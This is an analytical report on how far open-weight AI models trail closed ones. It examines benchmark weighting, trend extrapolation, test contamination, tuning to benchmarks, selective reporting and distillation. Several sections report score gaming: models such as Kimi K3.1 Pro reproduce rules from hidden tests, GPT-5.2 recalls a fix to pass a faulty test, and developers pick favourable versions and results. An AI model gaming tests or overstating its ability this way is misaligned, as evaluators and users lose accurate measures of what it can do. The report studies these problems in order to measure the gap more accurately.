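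Artificial Analysis sets the weights of its Intelligence Index by hand instead of inferring difficulty. By scaling01's count, agent work and short coding tasks made up 58% of the index in July. The weights that Artificial Analysis (2026) published for version 4.1 in June give the same total, with 20% for office work, 16% for command-line tasks, 14% for banking tasks and 8% for scientific programming.

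| Score | Tests | What decides their influence |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | 16 benchmarks | Five fields at 20% each: cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning, mathematics |
| ECI | 41 benchmarks | The fitted difficulty, slope and noise of each benchmark |
| Artificial Analysis v4.1, June 2026 | 9 tests | Set by hand: 58% agent work and coding, 42% knowledge, science and long documents |
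| Artificial Analysis v5, October 2026 | 9 tests | Set by hand: knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge at 25% each |

A test's influence on a combined score depends on how spread out its scores are, as well as on its published weight. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives 15% of the current index to AA-Briefcase, a set of long office projects. Models get a chess-style rating on it, and the index converts the rating to a score between 0 and 1 by subtracting 500 and dividing by 2,000. A lead of 400 rating points is then worth 3 points on the index. If Artificial Analysis had divided by 1,000, the same lead would be worth 6 points at the same weight.

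Artificial Analysis (2026) changed the mix of tests in its index in October, which moved the gap more than any recent model release had. It launched version 5 four days after Kimi K3.1 Pro was released. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 on both versions, but Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 55 to 46, widening the gap from 3 points to 12. The new version has harder coding and science tests, and for the first time most of its weight, 60%, is on tests with private questions or withheld answers. Either change could have lowered Kimi's score, and their effects can't be separated using the total scores alone. Version 5 also uses a new scale, so a 12-point gap on it is not necessarily four times as large a difference in capability as a 3-point gap on the old one.

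### Growing or shrinking

The mix of tests can even reverse the trend in the gap. *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, June 2026) extends a line through the backward-looking gap on the Artificial Analysis index. That gap had been shrinking since about the summer of 2024, and the line reaches zero around December 3, 2026.

The title was meant to mock such extrapolations. Dborin, a founder of the AI company Doubleword, repeated the calculation for 18 measures from Artificial Analysis and averaged the gaps. The average stayed almost flat, at just under five months for the whole period. Coding accounted for much of the difference. On the coding index, open-weight models had gone from 15 months behind to one or two, while on most other tests the gap had grown moderately. If one of 18 gaps shrinks by 13 months, the other 17 need to grow only about three weeks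 each to keep the average level. An index that gives coding a large weight will mainly reflect the shrinking coding gap.

The straight line was a poor way to forecast the gap in any case. It continues past zero, so a few months later it would have put open-weight models ahead of closed ones, with no explanation of how they got there.

On December 3 the gap was not zero on any index that reported it. Raschka counted Kimi K3.1 Pro as still 93 days behind on the Progress Index that day. Dborin's exact forecast can't be scored, because the index it used had changed by then. In September Artificial Analysis (2026) had dropped GPQA Diamond, on which the best models had saturated, and added private test sets. The Progress Index, which launched alongside version 5, is the closest thing to a successor.

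Long trends are also hard to measure because new tests suit old models badly. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) applied version 4.1 of the index to every model since 2023. The lag peaked at 9.8 months for DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024 and was 3.4 months for GLM-5.2 in June 2026. But the tests were so hard for the early models that their order was partly noise. The index placed a small model called Solar Mini above stronger open-weight models of its day, and yaroslavvb removed it by hand. The later shrinking looks steep because of the early part of the trend, which is the least reliable.

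SemiAnalysis uses new tests for each period instead. Its August 2026 study divides the history of language models into three eras (early scaling, reasoning and agents) and picks four benchmarks for each. On each benchmark, the era's best score counts as 100, and the composite is the plain average of the four. On its own era's tests, DeepSeek-V3 almost matched GPT-4o, with 94.1 points to 95.5, which puts it about seven months behind. On yaroslavvb's 2026 tests, it only matched the older Claude 3 Opus.

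SemiAnalysis then measures how long open-weight models took to match the first closed model of each era, and finds that this time halves from one era to the next. In the reasoning era, an updated DeepSeek-R1 matched o1-preview after 8.5 months. In the agent era, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months.

The halving pattern in catch-up time rests on three data points, and two of them depend on which models are compared. If the original DeepSeek-R1 counts as the model that caught up in the reasoning era, as in *How far behind are open models*, the catch-up time was 4.3 months and did not fall in the next era. In the agent era, GPT-5.2 outscored Opus 4.5 on SemiAnalysis' tests, and open-weight models took 6 months to match GPT-5.2. SemiAnalysis measures from Opus 4.5 because most experts date the era from that model.

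Catching up with the first model of an era is also different from catching up with the frontier, which keeps moving. SemiAnalysis reports that the leading closed labs released a model every 120 days on average in the reasoning era and every 51 days in the agent era. The 8.5-month wait in the reasoning era therefore covers about two releases and the 4.8-month wait in the agent era nearly three, although the later releases may have been smaller steps. The study is good evidence that techniques spread faster than they used to, but weaker evidence of the distance to the best closed model on a given day. Kimi K3 may even score above Claude Fable 5 in the study's composite, yet SemiAnalysis' staff still prefer Fable for their daily work.

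*How far behind are open models* found the opposite trend. By its measure, the gap was smallest in January 2025, around the release of DeepSeek-R1, and has grown since. The public and private benchmarks show the same pattern, and because they have no tests in common, a quirk of one test cannot explain it. But the evidence is thinner than the count of 17 benchmarks suggests. It consists of about 110 threshold crossings, and four of the eight private benchmarks are two versions each of FrontierMath and ARC-AGI. Some scores from 2023 and 2024 came from the developers, so the comparison with earlier years is less reliable than the trend since R1.

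The other estimates fall between these two. CAISI's May report does not say whether the American lead is growing or shrinking. Epoch AI's estimate rose from three months to four, but that change is within the error of the earlier figure. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) calls it surprising that closed models' lead had not grown, given how much more computing power their developers have.

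Part of the disagreement is about when to start the trend. The gap is widest in yaroslavvb's series at DeepSeek-V3, in December 2024. *How far behind are open models* finds its narrowest gap at DeepSeek-R1, in January 2025. R1 was a reasoning model and V3 was not, and its release removed much of the lag that had built up since the first closed reasoning models. A trend that starts just before R1 is more likely to slope downwards than one that starts just after it.

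## Contamination: test questions in the training data

IRT treats every correct answer as evidence of ability. But if the test questions were in a model's training data, the model may have remembered the answers, and its score then overstates how well it would do on unfamiliar questions.

Contamination differs from both learning the subject and benchmark-targeted tuning. A model that has read chemistry textbooks and then solves a GPQA question has the knowledge that GPQA tests. In benchmark-targeted tuning, a developer trains a model on tasks that resemble a benchmark without using its actual questions. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026), by the research group GAIR, distinguishes contamination from tuning by the evidence each leaves. A tuned model scores well on the benchmark and worse on altered or newly written versions of it. A contaminated model may do the same, but it can also write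 out test questions that are not in its prompt.

### How the questions get in

Developers train models on web pages and code that include copies of public benchmarks and sometimes their solutions. SWE-Bench Verified is especially exposed because its tasks come from bugs that programmers have already fixed in 12 open-source Python projects, and the fixes are on GitHub and described in the projects' release notes. Some benchmark authors put a canary string, a unique piece of text, in their files so that developers can find the files and remove them from training data. But a copy may lack the string, and *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) cites earlier work showing that rephrased questions often get past filters that look for matching runs of words.

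Evaluators can also expose a test themselves. To test a closed model, they usually send the questions to its developer's service, and the developer could keep them and train on them. An agent with web access can also look up answers during the test, which raises its score without contaminating the training data. DeepSWE, the coding test on which Kimi K3.1 Pro narrowly beat Claude Fable 5.2, guards against this by running agents without internet access. According to Epoch AI, DeepSWE's 113 tasks are newly written, and nobody has submitted their solutions to the original projects.

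### What memorised questions do to the gap

Suppose a model can solve a share p of a test's questions by skill, and has memorised a fraction f of the questions, spread evenly over easy and hard ones. It gets all the memorised questions right and a share p of the rest, so its score is

f + (1 − f)p = p + f(1 − p).

If a model has memorised a fraction f of the test questions and would otherwise answer a fraction p correctly, memorisation raises its score by f(1 − p). This gain is larger for the weaker model, which would have failed more of the memorised questions. So if a closed and an open-weight model have memorised the same fraction, the gap between their scores shrinks to (1 − f) times its true size.

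| Memorised questions | Closed model | Open-weight model | Closed model's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 50% | 10 points |
| 30% by both | 72% | 65% | 7 points |
| 30% by the open-weight model only | 60% | 65% | −5 points |
| 30% by the closed model only | 72% | 50% | 22 points |

In this example, the open-weight model needs to memorise only a fifth of the questions to draw level.

Converting scores to odds, as IRT does, reduces the distortion on moderately hard tests but not on very hard ones, which evaluators rely on to separate the best models. Contamination turns odds of o into (o + f)/(1 − f). When f is the same for both models, the ratio of their odds falls from 1.5 to 1.38 in the example above. If the true scores are 10% and 5%, the ratio falls from 2.1 to 1.17, and the lead on CAISI's scale shrinks from 130 points to 27.

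Equal contamination has less effect on a lag in months than on a gap in scores. Suppose the best closed model had a true score of 50% six months ago and 60% today, and the best open-weight model has 50% today. If all three have memorised 30% of the test, the closed models score 65% and 72%, the open-weight model scores 65%, and the lag is still six months. But the open-weight model is newer than the closed model it matches, so the test had more time to spread across the web before the open-weight model was trained. If only the open-weight model has memorised a tenth of the test, it scores 55%. Assuming closed scores rose in a straight line, closed models reached 55% three months ago, so the measured lag is three months instead of six. Public tests can therefore make the lag look too short even when open-weight and closed developers are equally careful.

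The fraction f counts only the questions that a model answers from memory, which can be far fewer than the questions in its training data. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) describes training a small open-weight model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on data that included three copies of every question from six benchmarks. The model averaged 53.3% on those benchmarks, against 42.5% for a version trained on a similar amount of clean data. By the formula, f was only about 0.19, although the model had seen every question. A version trained on 1.2 million clean examples scored 61.2%. *Gaperon* (2025) reports that an 8-billion-parameter model deliberately trained on test questions also gained less than expected.

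### Ways of detecting it

The most direct check for contamination is to write new questions that match an old benchmark's style and difficulty, as Zhang and colleagues did for grade-school arithmetic in 2024. A model that scores lower on the new questions may have memorized some of the old ones, or the new questions may be harder. Comparing how much several models' scores drop helps to distinguish the two explanations.

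Altering existing questions takes less work than writing new ones. MaxxBench, by Gavin Lo and Justin Lo, changes the requirements or starting code of 89 DeepSWE tasks. When GAIR repeated the test, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% on the original tasks to 62.5% on the altered ones, and Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. Kimi's drop of 15.8 points is about five times its lead over Fable 5.2 in Amazon's comparison on DeepSWE. But GAIR tested no closed models, and Lo and Lo found sharp drops for many agents, so Fable might fall as far. One would also expect such drops from benchmark-targeted tuning.

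Evaluators can check for contamination by comparing a model's accuracy on questions from before and after its training cutoff, the date at which its training data ends. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) tested models on 208 forecasting questions and found higher accuracy when the outcome was already known at the cutoff, by 5 percentage points for GPT-5.4 Mini and up to 26 for Claude Sonnet. On the 94 clean questions, Claude Opus dropped from 2nd place to 9th, and the small open-weight model Llama 3.1 8B rose from 14th to 6th. In this case, contamination made closed models look better relative to an open-weight one.

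But older and newer questions can differ in difficulty, and the method often gives mixed results. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) found Gemini 2.5 Pro 14.4% better on competition problems from before its cutoff. Only the International Mathematical Olympiad showed the effect consistently across models, though, and some other competitions showed the reverse. In *ORQA* (2026), a test of professional knowledge, 14 of 15 models did at least as well on questions from after their cutoffs, but there were only three such questions for GPT-5.4.

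Exact recall is the strongest evidence of contamination. GAIR gave base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants, a few solved examples and one question, then let them keep writing after the answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out the next questions in the test, in order and with the correct answers, and copied the misspelling "examble" from a programming problem. GAIR counted a question as leaked only if the model reproduced all of it, along with any answer options and the reference answer. This rule makes false alarms unlikely but misses questions the model only partly memorized, so a model with a count of zero may still have trained on test questions.

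### SWE-Bench Verified: closed models remember it too

OpenAI published SWE-Bench Verified in August 2024 and stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes two faults, contamination and bad tests.

To test for contamination, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview, all closed models, about each task. GPT-5 had up to 15 turns per task to draw out what the model remembered. In the strongest cases, a judge model checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much. All three models reproduced the original fix or the exact wording of the task for at least some tasks, and Gemini 3 Flash reproduced one fix when given only the task ID. OpenAI gives examples but no rate for each model, and it tested no open-weight models, so the audit can't show whether contamination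 helped open-weight or closed models more.

*BenchChecker* (2026) covers more systems, with 123 submissions to SWE-Bench Verified and 36 to a similar set of Java tasks. Its statistical test indicated that every closed model it analysed had been trained on the projects used in both benchmarks. When the researchers removed the tasks most likely to be contaminated, closed models' scores fell significantly.

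Contamination helps a model more when the tests are faulty. OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 tasks, chosen because its o3 model did not solve them consistently, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Some tests reject correct fixes that don't use a particular function name, and others check for features that the task description never mentions. A model that has memorized the original fix can meet these hidden requirements. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its reasoning on one of them, it cited from memory the software version that introduced a parameter the tests required but the task did not clearly ask for.

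The audited faults affect about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, so a model that hasn't seen the tasks in training is unlikely to score much above 84%. In July, CAISI measured Claude Mythos Preview at 89.6% and Claude Opus 4.8 at 87.1%, against 75.3% for GLM-5.2. Some of the closed models' lead may therefore come from recalling training data. These scores are only roughly comparable with the 84% figure, because CAISI used 489 of the tasks and measured the share of test cases passed, and strong models can sometimes guess the behavior a faulty test checks for.

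Even so, SWE-Bench Verified does not seem to exaggerate the gap overall. GPT-5.5 led GLM-5.2 by 5.7 points on it and by 36 points on PortBench, which CAISI describes as uncontaminated. Contamination that affected both models equally would need to cover 84% of SWE-Bench Verified to shrink a 36-point gap to 5.7 points, so the two tests must also differ in what they require.

The same is true of SWE-Bench Pro, which OpenAI recommended as a replacement after finding fewer and milder cases of recall there. *When the Ruler Is Wrong, No Measurement Matters* (2026) gives scores of 82.6% for GPT-5.5 and 76.2% for DeepSeek V4 Pro on that benchmark. On the newly written DeepSWE, VentureBeat reported 70% for GPT-5.5, and V4 Pro scored 8% in the same simple harness. The gap grew from 6 points to 62. DeepSWE's tasks are long, which could also widen the gap. For contamination alone to explain the change,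 it would have to cover 90% of SWE-Bench Pro, assuming it affected both models equally.

SWE-Bench Pro also has bad tests. In a later audit, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of its tasks are broken. By that estimate, a model that scores 82.6% must have passed broken tasks that make up at least about 13% of the benchmark, either because their tests are too lenient or because the model had information that the task description left out.

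### Does contamination differ between developers?

GAIR's tests show large differences between four Chinese developers of open-weight models. HumanEval is a set of short programming problems. The averages cover 20 benchmarks.

| Base model | HumanEval problems reproduced | Average score | Average with reproduced questions marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base | 9.1% | 77.95 | 76.48 |
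| Hy3-preview-Base (Tencent) | 6.7% | 79.86 | 78.55 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Base (Xiaomi) | 73.8% | 80.01 | 75.03 |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base (Baidu) | 96.3% | 85.17 | 68.55 |

ERNIE falls from first place to last when the questions it reproduced count as wrong. This correction is harsh because a model could have solved many of those questions without remembering them, so the last column is better read as a lower limit on the clean score than as an estimate of it. ERNIE reproduced 80.1% of GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and its score there drops from 91.2% to 17.2%. But it solved about 86% of the questions it did not reproduce (17.2 of the remaining 19.9 percentage points). On OpenBookQA, a science quiz, it solved 97% of the questions it did not reproduce, against 98.6% overall. Either memory added only a few points, or ERNIE also remembered many questions that it did not write out word for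 word.

*Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) examined 47 publicly released models and found contamination to be largely uniform across them, with rare, detectable exceptions that may include ERNIE. This suggests that contamination seldom changes the order of the models, but even uniform contamination shrinks the score gaps between them by the factor (1 − f).

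The evidence of contamination in Kimi K3.1 Pro, the current open-weight leader, is that it reproduces details of hidden tests. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of command-line tasks, Joachim Schaeffer and Tilman Räuker found that in 23.3% of its attempts, the model stated rules that exist only in the hidden tests as if they were in its instructions. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, never did. GAIR repeated the experiment with one attempt per task and found possible cases on 9 of 63 tasks for K3.1 Pro and 1 of 63 for K3. Separately, GAIR prompted K3.1 Pro to list its instructions for a task that required a harmony in the style of a Bach chorale. Its answer included the four vocal ranges that the hidden test checks, which the task does not mention.

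*K3.1 Pro让了一只手，仍吊打GPT-6 Astra* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 字母榜, reported that the model scored 65.7% on this benchmark at launch, against 58.2% for GPT-6 Astra and 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5. GAIR found possible cases of recall in 14% of the tasks it ran. If recall turned failure into success on about half of those tasks, it would account for the whole 7.5-point lead over GPT-6 Astra. That is plausible but unproven, and GAIR did not run the same check on GPT-6 Astra or Opus 5.5.

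Outsiders can study contamination more easily in open-weight models, especially when the developer publishes the base model. They usually can't test whether a closed base model keeps generating text after its answer, because closed developers seldom offer access to one. The published evidence of contamination is therefore likely to be stronger for open-weight models, even if closed models are just as contaminated. The same web data may also affect the largest models most. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) notes that larger models can memorise more text word for word.

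### Private tests that closed developers may have seen

On two families of private benchmarks, exposure could only have helped closed models, which would make the gap look too large. OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath, one of the two, and has access to most of its problems. This does not show that OpenAI trained on them, but if it did, even a little recall would matter. Remembering a fraction f of the problems raises a true score of p by f(1 − p), which is largest when p is low. A model with a true score of 30% that remembered a tenth of the problems would score 37%. It would then cross the 35% threshold in *How far behind are open models* too early, and the gap would be measured from too early a date. The bias applies only to thresholds that an OpenAI model crossed first, since other closed developers do not have this access.

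ARC-AGI's semi-private puzzles are not available for download, but evaluators have to send them to the companies that run the models. For closed models, those companies are the developers themselves. Open-weight models are usually tested through outside hosts, so their developers do not see the puzzles. ARC Prize, which runs the test, acknowledges some risk of leakage. Each request contains the puzzle without its solution, so a developer would have to solve it before training on it.

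The other private benchmarks in *How far behind are open models* also have this problem to some extent, because testing a closed model through its developer's service reveals the questions to the developer. CAISI's PortBench has the same asymmetry, since CAISI queried the OpenAI and Anthropic models through cloud services but ran GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on its own servers, where the Chinese developers could not see the tasks.

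## Tuning towards benchmarks, and what private tests show

Benchmark-targeted tuning, which practitioners call "benchmaxxing", improves a model's benchmark score more than its general skill, without using the benchmark's questions. According to *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, a developer might write new examples like the benchmark's, adapt the model to its answer format, or guess what its grader rewards. If open-weight developers do more of this than closed ones, the gap looks smaller than it is. The main evidence that they do is that open-weight models usually trail by more on private tests than on public ones.

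### Training on tasks like the test's

Developers now do much of their training by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever led to success. This requires an environment with a task, the tools to attempt it and an automatic check of the result. A benchmark for agents has the same parts. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) argues that any task defined precisely enough to be a benchmark is defined precisely enough to train on. Harbor, the software behind the command-line benchmark Terminal-Bench, is also a training platform. SemiAnalysis thinks developers can easily raise their scores on public benchmarks by building environments that closely mimic the tasks.

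*Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) compares small models trained by reinforcement learning on a benchmark's practice questions with others trained the same way on its test questions. The two groups scored almost the same on the test. Models trained to imitate worked answers did show the usual drop on unseen questions. So a developer who uses reinforcement learning may gain as much from practice questions as from the test itself. If so, keeping questions private protects a test less than one might expect. For example, ARC-AGI-2's semi-private puzzles come with public practice puzzles in the same format, and a developer can train on those.

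Some of the gain from such training is real skill. *Tmax* (2026) reports that a 9-billion-parameter model trained on command-line tasks also improved on other kinds of tasks and in harnesses it had not been trained in. It learned to use the command line for geometry problems from a mathematics competition, which Qwen 3.5 9B did not do. By contrast, *Open-World Evaluations* gives the example of training a model to always guess, which raises its score on multiple-choice medical questions but makes it worse at supporting clinical decisions.

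Nobody can tell from a public score alone how much of a gain is skill. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) describes Kimi K3.1 Pro, which overtook GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis' index, as a post-trained version of Kimi K3. Developers tune models to benchmarks during post-training, but models also learn to work as agents at that stage.

Choosing between versions of a model can inflate a score too. Suppose a developer has ten versions that would each solve half of all tasks of a certain kind, and tests them on a benchmark of 100 tasks. Chance moves each score by about 5 points, and the best of the ten will score about 58% on average. If the developer releases that version and reports its score, about 8 of those points are luck. With 500 tasks, luck adds about 3 points.

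The best-known case involves Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a 2025 study, found that Meta had tested 27 private versions there before releasing Llama 4, and that companies could withhold the scores of versions they did not release.

### Which results developers publish

Developers also choose which tests to report. Moonshot reported 35 benchmarks for Kimi K3, of which 24 tested vision and agent work, 8 tested coding, and 3 tested knowledge and reasoning. None covered cybersecurity, biology or long documents, and scaling01 notes that there was also no serious test of mathematics.

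Even in this skewed selection, Kimi K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of the 35 tests and Claude Fable 5 on only 12. The selection also included ProgramBench and SWE-Marathon, two long-task coding tests that scaling01 considers informative. scaling01 concludes that Kimi K3 was comparable to the American frontier models at coding, but that the results could not support any claim about its overall ability.

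Cybersecurity, one of the missing fields, turned out to have a large gap. A week after the launch, UK AISI and CAISI published results on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, against an average of 76.2% for the leading American models (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). Z.ai did not publish cybersecurity results for GLM-5.2 either. Neither omission proves that the developer had seen a bad score.

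Closed developers' published scores have similar problems. In September 2026, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic released models within a few days of each other. Marie (2026), in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, noted that by the published scores Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 would be the best coding agent, ahead of GPT-6 and far ahead of Fable 5.1. Marie did not believe this and blamed the companies for saying too little about their harnesses, prompts and tools. An estimate of the gap based on such scores can be too large or too small. CAISI and AISI avoid the problem by running the tests themselves.

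### Distillation

Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Defense One (2026) quotes an April White House memo warning that distillation lets foreign companies release products that "appear to perform comparably on select benchmarks". The wording implies that distillation raises test scores more than general skill.

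That could happen because the student learns from the answers to the prompts its developer sends. If those prompts resemble benchmark tasks, the student will improve on similar tasks. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* reproduces Anthropic's list of the skills Moonshot was after: agent work, coding, data analysis, computer use and vision. Those fields roughly cover 32 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published five months later. But customers pay for the same skills, so Moonshot also had a commercial reason to want them.

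Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives scores for smaller models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. MATH and AIME are sets of competition problems.

| Model | Active parameters | MATH | AIME | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (the teacher) | 37 billion | 97.3% | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen, 32B | 32 billion | 94.3% | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, 7B | 7 billion | 92.8% | 55.5% | 49.1% |
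| Distilled Qwen, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 83.9% | 28.9% | 33.8% |

The 7-billion-parameter student is 4.5 points behind its teacher on MATH and more than 22 behind on the other two tests. Someone who saw only the MATH scores would think it had nearly caught up. Epoch AI estimates that distillation cuts the computing power a developer needs severalfold for broad ability, and by far more for a narrow skill. It adds that distilled models may be more tuned to benchmarks, and that OpenAI's small "mini" models often do worse on tasks that need a lot of remembered knowledge. Even so, human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time.

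Experiments on small models do not settle whether distillation brings broad improvements. *Progress-Aware Distillation for Mitigating Stagnation in Small Language Model Agents* (2026) reports teaching agent skills to models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. Qwen3-4B's average on four general tests barely changed, from 66.2% to 66.5%, so the training had little effect on its other abilities. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) found a broader benefit from distillation during pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. It improved the student model's predictions by up to 8.9% on text unlike its training data and by up to 4.3% on similar text.

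Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects, doubts that distillation explains much of the leading open-weight models' strength. By Lambert's account, DeepSeek's share of the exchanges, about 150,000, was too small to matter for V4. Moonshot and MiniMax collected far more, perhaps 150 to 400 billion tokens between them, which could have improved their models noticeably. But Lambert's later post, *How distillation is used today*, argues that such data mostly gives a model its first examples in a new field, and that the long reinforcement learning that follows, on the model's own attempts, now accounts for more of the result. Fable 5 also came out too late for distillation from it to have helped Kimi K3 or GLM-5.2 much. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) likewise calls distillation a useful start, and argues that losing it would not slow Chinese laboratories greatly.

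Lambert helps build open models and supports them publicly, so this view suits Lambert's side, but some of Lambert's other judgements do not. In the February essay, Lambert writes that Chinese laboratories approach benchmarks differently and so look slightly closer to the frontier than they are. Lambert (2026) also called public benchmarks easier to overfit in *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, published the same month, and noted many complaints that Alibaba had tuned Qwen 3.5 to them. Some of that model's odd behaviour may have come from faults in Alibaba's own service.

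### Public and private tests in one study

*How far behind are open models* makes the broadest comparison of public and private tests. It finds a gap of 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 months on private ones, so by its figures public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. The study suggests this is because open-weight developers fail to filter out all the test data, train towards the tests, or both.

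The public and private benchmarks also differ in who ran them. The study audited each one, with these results:

| Who produced the scores | Public benchmarks | Private benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| One independent evaluator, with the same set-up for every model | GPQA Diamond, MATH Level 5, OTIS Mock AIME | WeirdML, SimpleBench, METR Time Horizons |
| Mostly one evaluator, with some reservation | Aider Polyglot, Humanity's Last Exam | FrontierMath, FrontierMath Tier 4, FictionLiveBench, ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2 |
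| Largely developers or other submitters, or set-ups that varied | GSM8K, MMLU, MMLU-Pro, Terminal-Bench | None |

Developers can choose favourable settings when they test their own models. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, every open-weight data point came from five scores the study added by hand from public or developers' own reports. Part of the difference between public and private tests may therefore come from self-reporting, which would shorten the gap on public tests even if nobody had tuned a model to those tests. Comparing only the three independently run tests in each column would be cleaner, but the study does not do this.

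The study sorted its benchmarks into four categories and found the largest gap in reasoning, but all three reasoning benchmarks were private. This gap may mean that open-weight models are weaker at reasoning puzzles, or that they are weaker on any test their developers could not tune them for.

The private tests also covered few recent open-weight models. A reader pointed out that ARC-AGI-2's official results stopped at Kimi K2.5, from January, and that the last Chinese model METR had measured was Kimi K2. The reader asked about counting CAISI's 46% score for DeepSeek V4 Pro on ARC-AGI-2, and one of the study's authors agreed that this would give gaps of about 5 months behind three closed models from November 2025, and 8 to 9 months behind Grok 4 or GPT-5 Pro. The study left the score out because CAISI's set-up differed from the official one. With more results for recent open-weight models,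 the gap on private tests might have been somewhat shorter.

Results already differed between kinds of test before the 2026 models. DeepSeek-R1 soon matched o1-preview on several benchmarks, but *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* found that R1 never quite caught up on WeirdML, and that no other open-weight model had done so 11 months after o1-preview's release. The people who run WeirdML wrote the 2026 study, so they know the benchmark's results well, but they also chose to include it.

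### CAISI's tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI ran all the tests itself, on nine benchmarks in five fields that it had chosen in advance. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved. Opus 4.6 is one of the two closed models that V4 Pro matched in DeepSeek's own figures, and GPT-5.4 mini is a small, cheap closed model.

| Benchmark | Field | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
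| GPQA Diamond | Science | 96 | 91 | 90 | 87 |
| FrontierScience | Science | 79 | 72 | 74 | 74 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Mathematics | 100 | 92 | 97 | 90 |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 96 | 95 | 96 | 93 |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 99 | 94 | 96 | 92 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software | 81 | 79 | 74 | 73 |
| PortBench (private) | Software | 78 | 60 | 44 | 41 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | Abstract reasoning | 79 | 63 | 46 | No result |
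| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Cybersecurity | 71 | 46 | 32 | 32 |

On the first six tests, V4 Pro averages 87.8%, against 87.2% for Opus 4.6 and 91.8% for GPT-5.5. These results agree with DeepSeek's claim that its model was level with Opus 4.6. On the last three, none of which DeepSeek's report included, V4 Pro averages 41%, against 56% for Opus 4.6 and 76% for GPT-5.5. Whether the lag comes out at two months or eight depends largely on how much those three tests count.

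Differences between percentage scores shrink near the top of the scale, but odds show the same pattern. GPT-5.5's odds of success were 4.5 times V4 Pro's on PortBench and 5.2 times on CTF-Archive-Diamond, close to the ratio on ARC-AGI-2. The ratio was 2.7 on GPQA Diamond and 1.5 on SWE-Bench Verified.

GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% on PortBench. V4 Pro, released about two months earlier, had scored 43.8%. The margins of error, 4.5 and 5.4 points, are too wide to rank the two, though CAISI thought Z.ai was probably right to call GLM-5.2 the strongest open-weight model for coding, if coding includes cybersecurity. Opus 4.8, which Z.ai had placed just above GLM-5.2, scored 60.7%, and the older Opus 4.6 scored 60%. Both versions of Opus lead the open-weight models by much more than the margins of error.

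### Does a low private score mean tuning?

The public SWE-Bench Verified and the private PortBench both test programming, so a model tuned to the public test should do worse on the private one than its public score suggests. V4 Pro fits this pattern when compared with Opus 4.6, which it trails by 5 points on SWE-Bench Verified and 16 on PortBench.

Results from GPT-5.4 mini, a closed OpenAI model, weaken this inference. It scored 73% on the public SWE-Bench Verified and 41% on the private PortBench, close to V4 Pro's 74% and 44%. The two models were also level on FrontierScience and CTF-Archive-Diamond. GPT-5.4 mini may itself have benefited from distillation or tuning, so the similarity doesn't rule them out for V4 Pro. But V4 Pro's results don't require an explanation specific to open-weight or Chinese developers.

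The evidence of tuning is slightly stronger for GLM-5.2. It scored 75.3% on SWE-Bench Verified, and a straight line through the scores of GPT-5.4 mini and Opus 4.6 predicts about 48% on PortBench for a model with that score. GLM-5.2 scored about 7 points less, or one and a half times its margin of error. But Opus 4.8 falls much further below the line. It beat Opus 4.6 by 8 points on SWE-Bench Verified and by less than a point on PortBench. If a shortfall on PortBench were proof of tuning, the case against Opus 4.8 would be stronger than the case against GLM-5.2.

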